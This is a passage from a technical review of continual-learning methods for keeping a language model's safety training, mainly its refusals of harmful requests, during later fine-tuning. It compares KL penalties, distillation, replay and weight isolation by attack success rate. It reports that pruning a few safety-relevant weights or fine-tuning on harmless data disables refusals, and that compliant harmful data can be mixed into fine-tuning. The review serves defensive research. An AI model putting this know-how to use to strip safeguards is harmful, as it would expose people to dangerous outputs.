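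This method keeps outputs close to the earlier model's only on the new task's inputs. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that new images may represent the old task poorly, but in their experiments the network still did far better on the old task than after ordinary fine-tuning. Tests of A-LTM, a nearly identical method, showed much larger drops in old-task performance, and its developers concluded that old data was necessary. They had started from small datasets and moved to large ones, whereas Li and Hoiem started from a well-trained network and added smaller tasks.

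Li and Hoiem's network had separate output layers for old and new classes, but a language model uses one output layer for everything, so matching the old model on the new training examples interferes with learning the new answers. This matching also does not directly preserve the old model's refusals if the new data contains no harmful requests.

Dark Experience Replay matches outputs on old inputs instead. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, store past inputs $x$ in a buffer $M$ along with the logits $z$ that the network gave at the time. New training then minimizes

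$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z) \sim M} \, \lVert z - h_\theta(x) \rVert^2$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the network's current logits for the same input. The method covers whatever the buffer contains. It outperformed established methods on standard image benchmarks, and it doesn't need to know where one task ends and the next begins, because it records logits throughout training. Some of those logits therefore come from a network that was still learning. A developer who wants to preserve a finished model would do better to record them all from that model.

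Storing a language model's logits for a million tokens of text would take 200 GB, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 2 bytes per logit. Keeping a frozen copy of the model and recomputing its predictions usually takes fewer resources, and the KL penalty on self-generated samples works this way.

### The KL penalty in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the kind of alignment training that rewards a language model for high scores from a second model. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the usual objective, which training tries to maximize:

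$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left( \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \parallel \pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \right)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage. Developers use the penalty partly to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the scoring, but it is also a form of output matching. It covers the prompts used in this training and the responses the current model writes to them. It can penalise a new behaviour as soon as the model shows it on those prompts, but if the training uses only maths problems, the penalty does not directly protect refusals.

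The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the old model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of $e^2$, or 7.4, and the ideal model answers correctly 45% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is nearly 500 million, so the ideal model is almost always correct.

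KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Forward KL puts the reference model first, and reverse KL, used here, puts the model in training first. If the reference model gave "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, a trained model that always wrote "cat" would have a reverse KL of 0.36 but an infinite forward KL. Reverse KL penalizes the model lightly for dropping one of its old answers but heavily for adopting an answer to which the reference model gave a very low probability.

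### Predicting forgetting from the new task

Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, which means it trains on outputs from the current model. Supervised fine-tuning is usually offline, which means it trains on a fixed set of answers, often written by people or another model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, using maths, science questions and tool use as new tasks, and on a robot-control model learning to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at equal success on the new task. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The reward depended only on correctness, and the objective had no KL penalty.

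As GRPO improved the models on the new tasks, their scores on six unrelated tests barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar success on the new tasks only with substantial forgetting, and in maths even small gains came with a lot of forgetting.

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, GRPO trains on the model's own answers and makes wrong ones less likely. The researchers tested these two differences separately on the science task with two more methods. One trained only on the model's own correct answers and behaved like GRPO. The other trained offline but included wrong answers to avoid, and it forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. GRPO's reduced forgetting therefore came from training on the model's own outputs.

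To find out what predicts forgetting, they took a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing and tell odd digits from even ones, trained it further on the digits alone, and measured what it forgot about clothing. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could solve the task in many ways. A curve based on forward KL from the original network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Weight change scaled by Fisher information, the quantity EWC penalizes, explained 58%, and the plain sum of weight changes explained 34%. Weight distance was therefore a much weaker predictor of forgetting than KL, but EWC may still help, since these runs didn't use it. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71% of the variation.

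Two fine-tuned models can both always answer correctly while one is much further from the original model in KL. Suppose the original gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5, a long correct answer with probability 0.4 and a short correct answer with probability 0.1. Rewarding correctness alone removes the wrong answers and keeps the 4-to-1 ratio of long to short answers, for a reverse KL of log 2, or 0.69. Fine-tuning on a dataset of short correct answers moves all the probability to those answers, for a reverse KL of log 10, or 2.30.

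Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under assumptions that real networks don't fully meet, that on-policy training with a right-or-wrong reward reaches the perfect solution with the lowest reverse KL from the original model, out of all the perfect solutions available. For the digit task, they also built supervised labels that were as close as possible to the original network's predictions while being fully correct. Training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so fixed data is not harmful in itself. They could not explain why a large KL on the new task should damage old skills.

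### Where the prediction fails

Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles, then measured losses on the other two tasks, as well as on a maths test and two safety datasets. When Llama 3.1 8B learned the puzzles from a larger model's answers, its puzzle score rose by 25.5 points, but its average score on the other tests fell by 36.4. With GRPO, its puzzle score rose by 60.4 points and its average on the other tests did not fall.

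Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following. But the experiments set $\beta$ to 0.05, which restrains a model very little when rewards are 0 or 1, so the result is weak evidence about stronger penalties. As in *RL's Razor*, on-policy data seemed to matter most. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers caused severe forgetting when all the answers were generated before training, but mild forgetting or none when the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. In a simulation with simple bell curves, however, on-policy training also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

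KL divergence correlated less strongly with forgetting here, at 0.52 across all models, methods and tasks. This table gives the average number of points lost on other tasks, with the KL divergence from the original model in brackets.

| Model and new task | Fixed answers from the original model | Fixed answers from a larger model | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
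| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B, puzzles | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen 1.5B, puzzles | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

GRPO has the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row. But between the two supervised methods, the one with the higher KL forgot less in four of six rows. Some of these reversals may be noise, because each KL estimate used only 100 examples. The single correlation also mixes tasks whose KL values differ by a factor of a hundred, which probably lowers it.

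KL divergence measured on the new task is still a useful warning sign, since it takes little compute and needs no old data. It works best for comparing runs on the same task. It can't show which old behaviours have got worse, so it doesn't replace testing them directly.

### Distilling from an earlier checkpoint

On-policy distillation combines output matching with on-policy training. The model in training, called the student, writes a response. A frozen teacher then computes how likely it would have been to write each token, and training minimizes the reverse KL at each step:

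$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \left[ \log \pi_\theta(y_{t+1} \mid y_{\leq t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_{t+1} \mid y_{\leq t}) \right]$$

The developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation after pretraining, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). The technique can also restore lost behaviour if the teacher is an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy) of the same model.

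Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a test in which the lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, either alone or mixed with chat responses written by the original model. The lab then distilled from the original model on general chat prompts, without using the documents again.

| Model | Company knowledge | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
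| After documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered most of the lost instruction following, and the model's score on company knowledge rose as well. The test didn't measure refusals.

No mixture of documents and chat kept the original 85%, and neither did chat data alone. In a separate test, fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own unmodified responses also made it worse at following instructions. The lab's likely explanation, as with the ordinary loss on self-generated replay, is that sampling noise moves the model a little at each step, so its old responses gradually stop being on-policy. On-policy distillation avoids this by comparing the student's latest responses with a fixed teacher.

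Recovery was less complete in a later study, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on science questions lowered its average score on six general tests from 65.5 to 53.4, and distilling from the original model raised it only to 60.2. After fine-tuning on tool use, the same method raised the average from 56.0 to 63.7.

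A single checkpoint may not be the best teacher for every task. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) reports that checkpoints from earlier in a reinforcement learning run solve many tasks that the best checkpoint fails, even when their overall accuracy is lower. Using several of them as teachers improved average performance over GRPO in all five areas tested, but the resulting model still failed some tasks that earlier checkpoints had solved, and its performance on some others declined.

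The direction of the KL may also matter. In *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026), students trained with forward KL fell below their original scores on instruction following and open-ended chat at both model sizes, while those trained with reverse KL improved on both tests. But Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that forward KL worked best in their method, so neither direction is a safe default.

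### A model as its own teacher

Distilling from an earlier checkpoint restores old behaviour but can't teach anything the checkpoint didn't know. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues' method, self-distillation fine-tuning, gives the teacher extra information. The student sees only a question $x$. The teacher is the same model with a worked example answer $c$ added to its prompt, and the student learns to match it on the student's own responses:

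$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\left( \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \parallel \pi(\cdot \mid x, c) \right)$$

The model solved 42% of the tool-use training questions on its own and all of them when given the example answers. With those answers, it also stayed closer to its original behaviour than a model fine-tuned on them, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

This table compares the two ways of training. The original model averaged 65.5 on the general tests.

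| New task | New-task score, fine-tuning | New-task score, self-distillation | General tests, fine-tuning | General tests, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

After self-distillation on science, the model's instruction-following score fell from 74.3 to 66.8. The averages hide this loss because a gain in programming partly offset it. Self-distillation also took about four times as long as fine-tuning. On a model with 3 billion weights, it did worse than fine-tuning because the model was too weak to make good use of the examples.

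Freezing the teacher's weights made training stable, but the student learned less. Using the current student as the teacher made training diverge. The researchers settled on a moving average of the student's weights, so the student is kept close to a teacher that slowly changes with it. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes the method as a reverse-KL update with an evolving teacher.

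Evidence is mixed on a related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which gives feedback or a correct solution to the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced the method, reports that SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO after training on programming. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when they trained a model on maths, science, tool use and programming in turn.

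SDPO learned faster at first, reaching 56.4% on maths with a frozen teacher, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, its maths score had dropped to 34.4% and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from the model's 48.9% before this training. With a fast-moving teacher, SDPO's scores collapsed to near zero after the third task. GRPO ended with higher scores than the original model in every category. A good result on one new task is therefore weak evidence that a method will perform well over several.

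Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to the teacher's extra information. In the example with long and short answers, a teacher that has seen a short solution may favour the short style, although both styles are correct. A student that matches this teacher reaches a KL of 2.30, when 0.69 would have been enough to make every answer correct. They prove that this kind of excess is never negative, and is zero only if the teacher changes nothing beyond what success requires. Taking an equal average of the earlier weights and the weights after maths training undid some of the harm. It raised the score on a hard science test from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to the original 62.9%, but lost some of the gain in maths.

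### Preserving the earlier model's faults

A matching loss reaches zero when the new model gives the same probabilities as the reference, whether or not the reference was right. If the reference complied with 6% of harmful requests and refused 11% of harmless ones, a perfect copy would do the same. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability, but the teacher may assign high probability to bad behaviour. Students can also copy small quirks. In self-distillation fine-tuning, they sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." because the teacher had a text in its prompt, even though they had been given no text to refer to. Leaving the first few tokens of each response out of the loss mostly fixed this.

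Matching can also work against a correction. If new training teaches the model to refuse a request it used to answer, a matching term on the same request pulls it back towards answering. The developer can drop such prompts from the matching set or replace the old model's outputs with corrected ones, but has to find those prompts first. The method doesn't directly preserve faults that the matching prompts never bring out, but it doesn't remove them either.

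*Agentic-OPD* automates this kind of filter. It distils only on problems where the older checkpoint does better than the student, and only on the student's failed attempts. This requires a reliable way to tell success from failure, which is easier for questions with known answers than for borderline requests, where the old model may have been too strict or too lenient.

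## Giving old and new training separate parameters

Parameter isolation gives old learning the strongest protection available because training never updates the weights that store it. A penalty only discourages changes to those weights, whereas isolation prevents them. In their survey *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025) cite earlier work that suggests isolating parameters by either giving new knowledge new resources or keeping old and new learning from overlapping in a network of fixed size.

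### Adding columns or reusing spare weights

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, add a whole new network, which they call a column, for each task. They train the first column, freeze it, and start the next one with random weights. Each layer of the new column takes input from the layer below it in its own column and in every older one. With a single old column, the layer's output is

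$$h_i^{\text{new}} = f\left( W_i \, h_{i-1}^{\text{new}} + U_i \, h_{i-1}^{\text{old}} \right)$$

Here $h_i^{\text{new}}$ and $h_i^{\text{old}}$ are the outputs of layer $i$ in the two columns, $W_i$ holds the new column's own weights, $U_i$ holds the weights on the connections from the old column, and $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each additional old column adds another term like the last one. The connections run only from old columns to new ones, so a new column can use what an old one computes without changing the old column's answers.

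The old columns also help with new tasks. On Atari games, networks with two columns averaged 132% of the training score of networks that learned each game from scratch. Ordinary fine-tuning, which destroys the old skill, averaged 133%, and networks with four columns averaged 141%.

The main drawback is size. For a language model with 7 billion weights, each full-sized column would add at least 14 GB. Rusu and colleagues found that new columns used only a fraction of their capacity, so smaller ones might be enough. Someone also has to specify the task so that the network uses the right column.

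*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) fits several tasks into one network. After training on a task, it sets the smallest half or three-quarters of the weights in each layer to zero, briefly retrains the remaining weights to recover the lost accuracy, and then freezes them. Training on the next task changes only the zeroed weights, but the network can also use the frozen ones. A stored mask records which weights each task uses, and applying it restores the network exactly as it was for that task.

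They started with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and added three tasks: recognizing birds, cars and flowers. This table gives the error rates when they zeroed three-quarters of the available weights each time. The Learning without Forgetting column is for Li and Hoiem's output-matching method.

| Task | Learning without Forgetting | PackNet | Separate networks |
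|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 39.2% | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Birds | 30.4% | 25.0% | 22.6% |
| Cars | 23.0% | 15.8% | 14.0% |
| Flowers | 15.2% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| Total size | 562 MB | 595 MB | 2,173 MB |

Pruning raised PackNet's error on ImageNet from 28.4% to 30.9% before the network learned anything new, and the error did not change after that. A developer who used this method to protect a model's refusals would have to test them after pruning, since the method preserves the pruned model rather than the original.

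The spare weights also run out. If each task uses a quarter of the weights that are still free, 32% of the network's weights are free after four tasks and less than 6% after ten.

### One adapter per task

LoRA isolates tasks in language models with far fewer parameters, because it trains only adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices that are tiny compared with the model. A developer can freeze the base model, train a separate adapter for each task, and load whichever one a request needs. Switching off every adapter restores the original model exactly.

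The difficulty is routing, or choosing the adapter for each request. A company with a separate support page for each product can choose by page, but a general assistant receives requests without labels, and some of them need two skills at once. If the right adapter answers 80% of questions correctly and a wrong one 20%, a router that chooses correctly 90% of the time gives an overall accuracy of 74%. If the router chooses correctly only 70% of the time, overall accuracy drops to 62%.

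Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained the language model T5 on 15 tasks in turn in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*. Their results suggest how much a task label can help. Progressive Prompts, which trains a short prefix for each task and needs the task's label when the model is used, averaged 77.9%, almost matching the 78.1% of 15 separately fine-tuned models. L2P, which selects prefixes from a shared pool according to the input, averaged only 56.1%. The two methods differ in other ways, so poor selection may not explain the whole gap.

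Routing also complicates safety. Training on harmless maths can weaken refusals, as *RefusalGuard* reported for two models, and the router may send a harmful request to the maths adapter if it is worded as a maths problem. Developers therefore have to test refusals with each adapter switched on, including on requests the router should send elsewhere.

### O-LoRA and orthogonal updates

Wang and colleagues' own method, O-LoRA, needs no router because all its adapters stay on together. For each new task it freezes the earlier adapters and trains another one, with a penalty that pushes the new update into different directions. In an update $B_t A_t$ for task $t$, the columns of $B_t$ are the directions in which the adapter can move the layer's output. The loss is

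$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_{i<t} \lVert B_i^\top B_t \rVert^2$$

where the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. If an earlier adapter uses the direction (1, 0) and the new one uses (0.6, 0.8), their product is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.36. If the new one uses (0, 1), the directions are orthogonal, or at right angles, and the penalty is zero.

An older method kept new updates orthogonal to the gradients of old tasks, but it had to store those gradients, which is impractical for a large model. O-LoRA instead keeps new updates orthogonal to the old adapters' directions, on the hypothesis that these are the directions the old tasks are sensitive to.

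This table shows the average accuracy of a version of T5 after it trained on the last task, for a standard benchmark built from five text-classification datasets and for the 15-task sequence.

| Method | Standard benchmark | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter, trained on every task in turn | 43.7% | 1.6% |
| New adapter per task, earlier ones frozen | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| O-LoRA | 75.8% | 69.6% |
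| Training on all tasks together | 80.0% | 76.5% |

Most of the gain came from freezing the old adapters, and orthogonality added another 8 to 9 points. In the 15-task runs, the strength of the penalty varied between tasks and between task orders. A developer who receives the tasks one at a time would have to guess these settings.

O-LoRA did not fully protect general knowledge. An instruction-tuned LLaMA model with 7 billion weights scored 37.5% on MMLU before learning the standard benchmark's tasks and 33.6% afterwards, even though training did not change its base weights. Without the penalty, the score fell to 28.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

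O-LoRA's penalty separates the directions of the updates, but a new adapter can still change the layer's output on old inputs. In a layer with two outputs, for example, an adapter that uses the direction (0, 1) changes only the second output, but later layers use both. The number of orthogonal directions is also limited, so a layer with 4,096 outputs can hold at most 512 fully orthogonal adapters of rank 8. Wang and colleagues note that O-LoRA still needs testing on hundreds of tasks.

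### Updating a few memory slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning isolates new learning on a much finer scale. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, use a language model in which a memory layer replaces one of the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. The memory layer is a large table of slots, each with a key and a value. For every token, the model finds the keys that best match its current internal state and combines their values. In the main experiments, a model with 1.3 billion weights had a million slots and used 32 of them per token in each of four parallel lookups.

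Updating every slot that a batch uses still causes severe forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore look for slots that the new text uses heavily and other text rarely uses. They borrow a score called TF-IDF from document search:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \, \log \frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is how often the new batch uses slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of background batches, and $n_i$ is how many of those use the slot. With 1,000 background batches, a slot that gets 1% of the new batch's lookups but is used by 999 background batches scores about 0.00001. A slot that gets only 0.2% of the lookups but is used by just nine background batches scores 0.0092, roughly 900 times as much. Training changes only the values of the top-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

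In the main test, the model learned 1,000 facts from the quiz dataset TriviaQA one at a time, with each batch holding paraphrases of a single fact. Sparse memory fine-tuning updated the top 500 slots per batch. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions. They scored answers with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. In another test, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages. The sparse method again matched the others on the new material and forgot much less.

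Sparse training used plain gradient descent in these comparisons, while the other methods used AdamW, a variant of Adam. Sparse training still forgot less when every method used AdamW, so the choice of optimizer doesn't explain the whole gap in forgetting. Full fine-tuning and LoRA forgot less with plain gradient descent than with AdamW, but they also learned less.

The protection depends on the background text. When Lin and colleagues ranked slots against TriviaQA instead of general web text, the model forgot considerably more. To protect slots that support refusals, the background text would probably have to include harmful requests, just as a replay buffer does. The experiments covered only factual learning, for which a model could look up documents instead, so they don't show that the method works for skills or values.

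Most existing models have no memory layers. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added them to a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights by replacing three feed-forward blocks, then trained the new layers on general conversations to repair the damage from the replacement. Fine-tuning the memory layers on new facts afterwards caused less forgetting than fine-tuning the whole model. But the conversion had discarded some of the original weights, which is a drawback when the goal is to preserve the original behaviour. Goyal and colleagues also tried choosing which memory slots to update by each slot's contribution to a KL divergence between new and background usage. This worked better than TF-IDF on one dataset and worse on another.

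### Whether LoRA forgets less

Many developers expect LoRA to forget less than full fine-tuning, even without extra protection. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) provided much of the early evidence in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics and measured forgetting on three tests of common sense and school science.

After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, full fine-tuning solved 26.3% of programming problems and averaged 54.5% on the general tests. LoRA with a high rank of 256 solved 22.4% and averaged 61.7%. When trained on programming questions and answers, LoRA at that rank matched full fine-tuning (49.8% and 49.7%) and still forgot less. When trained on mathematical questions, it forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning, which gave a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Lower ranks generally learned less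 and forgot less, so the rank acts somewhat like the penalty strength $\lambda$ in other methods.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared LoRA and fully fine-tuned models that had learned the new task equally well. The LoRA models usually forgot less, but at high learning rates they forgot more. The researchers traced LoRA's forgetting to "intruder dimensions". Any weight matrix can be broken down into directions, each with its own strength, and an intruder dimension is a strong direction in the fine-tuned matrix that resembles none of the original ones. LoRA often produced them and full fine-tuning almost never did. In one Llama model, shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%.

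Intruder dimensions accumulate when developers merge one adapter after another into the weights. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, and its performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA adapters merged this way than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. They recommend keeping adapters separate, which again requires a way to choose the right adapter for each input.

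*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) reports the opposite result for the language model BERT on four tasks. Average forgetting was 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning. But the LoRA models had less to forget because they had learned the tasks less well, and their final accuracy was lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%. EWC had 15.5% forgetting and the highest final accuracy, 67.0%, though in separate runs with different seeds. Pandey used the same low learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, while in Shuttleworth and colleagues' sequence LoRA learned the first task as well as full fine-tuning did. This difference in how well LoRA learned may explain much of the disagreement.

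Pandey also froze different shares of BERT's weights without LoRA. Forgetting dropped sharply once more than about 95% were frozen, so LoRA's advantage in these runs probably came from training so few parameters. However, when the sequence grew to six tasks, performance on one task fell substantially even though average forgetting was low.

Other recent results are less favourable to LoRA. Marek and colleagues found that it learned less and forgot more, and in Lin and colleagues' test, a model trained with LoRA lost most of its score on old questions. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also reports a substantial loss of earlier knowledge with plain LoRA. A curvature-based penalty similar to EWC's reduced that loss by about 4 percentage points. LoRA alone therefore cannot be relied on to prevent forgetting, and a fair comparison with another method has to hold performance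 on the new task equal.

### Locating and freezing safety-related weights

Isolation would be most useful for safety if a model kept its refusals in a few weights that a developer could freeze. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for such weights in Meta's Llama-2-chat models. They estimated how much the loss would change if a weight were zero:

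$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D} \left| W_{ij} \, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

They computed this score once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Removing these weights, less than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. When they instead removed the weights with the highest refusal scores, including those that also mattered for ordinary instructions, accuracy fell to about 35%. Refusal evidently shares many weights with the model's other abilities.

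They then froze the weights most important for safety and fine-tuned the rest of the 7-billion-weight model on harmless Alpaca examples. This table gives the attack success rate afterwards.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped after fine-tuning on 10 examples but made little difference after 50 or 100, even with two-thirds of the weights frozen. The test had only 100 prompts, so the drop from 94% to 89% could be chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. Even if removing a weight shows that a behaviour depends on it, keeping that weight may not be enough to preserve the behaviour.

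More recent evidence on which parts of a model hold its safety training is weak. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined how ordinary training examples pull a safety-trained model back towards its pretrained weights. In the final layer of a Qwen and a Llama model, examples with large gradients pulled more strongly in that direction than examples with moderate gradients, but the middle layers showed no such difference. The correlations were modest, between 0.18 and 0.41, and the components involved differed between the two models. They used their findings to filter training data and did not test whether freezing the final layer would preserve refusals.

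### Frozen weights, changed behaviour

A two-layer model shows how a behaviour can change while the weights behind it stay fixed. Suppose the model receives two numbers, $x_1$ for how harmful a request is and $x_2$ for how strongly it asks for an answer. The first layer computes a harm signal $h_1 = 2x_1$ and a request signal $h_2 = x_2$. The second layer computes a refusal score,

$$s = v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2, \qquad v_1 = 1, \; v_2 = -1$$

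and the model refuses when $s$ is positive. A harmful request (1, 1) gives $s = 2 - 1 = 1$, so the model refuses. A harmless one (0, 1) gives $s = -1$, so it answers.

Setting $v_1$ to zero would end the refusals, but setting $v_2$ to zero would not. A search that works by removing parts of the model would therefore identify the harm signal and $v_1$ as the safety-related part. Suppose a developer freezes the whole first layer and $v_1$, then trains the model to answer harmless requests more confidently. The harm signal is zero on every training example, so $v_1$ would not have changed even without the freeze. Training lowers $v_2$, say to −3, and the harmful request now scores 2 − 3 = −1. The model complies, even though none of the weights the search identified have changed.

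Changes before the frozen part can have the same effect, as this table shows for the harmful request:

| What changes | Harm signal | Request signal | Refusal score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 1 | Refuses |
| Training lowers $v_2$ to −3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | Complies |
| An earlier adapter cuts $x_1$ to a quarter | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | Complies |
| A new prompt triples $x_2$ | 2 | 3 | −1 | Complies |

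In the last two rows, both layers' weights stay the same, and the new prompt involves no training. The second row resembles what Guo and colleagues saw in Llama-3.1-8B, where the refusal signal survived fine-tuning but a signal for compliance became stronger.

Freezing guarantees the old behaviour only if every parameter used between input and output is frozen and the inputs stay the same. Progressive networks and PackNet meet this condition when they use the old task's own column or mask, and a LoRA model meets it when its adapters are off. A developer could therefore use the frozen original to screen requests and the adapted model to write the answers. This would preserve the original decisions about whether to answer identical prompts, but it would require running a second model. It would not constrain what the adapted model writes for requests that pass the screening.

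## Choosing a method to preserve safety training

Researchers have directly compared many of these methods on only one trained value, refusal of harmful requests. Their results can seem to conflict, mainly because the studies used different starting models, safety examples and tests.

### Six methods on one model

Alssum and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They safety-trained the LLaMA2-7B base model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on harmless data for school maths, sentiment in film reviews or Python programming.

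A-GEM removes the part of each gradient that would raise the loss on stored safety examples. Refresh Learning replays these examples and adds a brief unlearning step before each update. MagMax merges the changes from safety training and task training by keeping the larger change to each weight.

The first number in each cell is the attack success rate and the second is the score on the new task, both in percent.

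| Method | Maths | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |

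The last three methods use stored safety examples throughout training, and all three kept attack success below 2% on every task. They needed only 5% as many examples as the new task had.

With EWC, the model learned maths almost as well as without protection but still complied with 44.8% of harmful requests. On code, EWC cut the programming score from 20.7% to 8.5%. Its penalty was probably too weak for maths and too strong for code, so a developer would have to tune it separately for each task.

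The low attack success rate with Learning without Forgetting is surprising because the method used no harmful requests during fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues' version matched the earlier model's last internal state on the new task's examples. Keeping that state steady on maths problems apparently protected refusals too, but it lowered the maths score by 4.4 points.

### Harmful examples in the training data

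A company that fine-tunes models for customers can't assume that the customers' data is harmless. Alssum and colleagues therefore replaced part of the maths data with harmful requests and compliant answers. This table gives the attack success rate in percent. Lisa is the defence described earlier that led to high over-refusal.

| Harmful share of data | No protection | Learning without Forgetting | Lisa | Dark Experience Replay |
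|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.0 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
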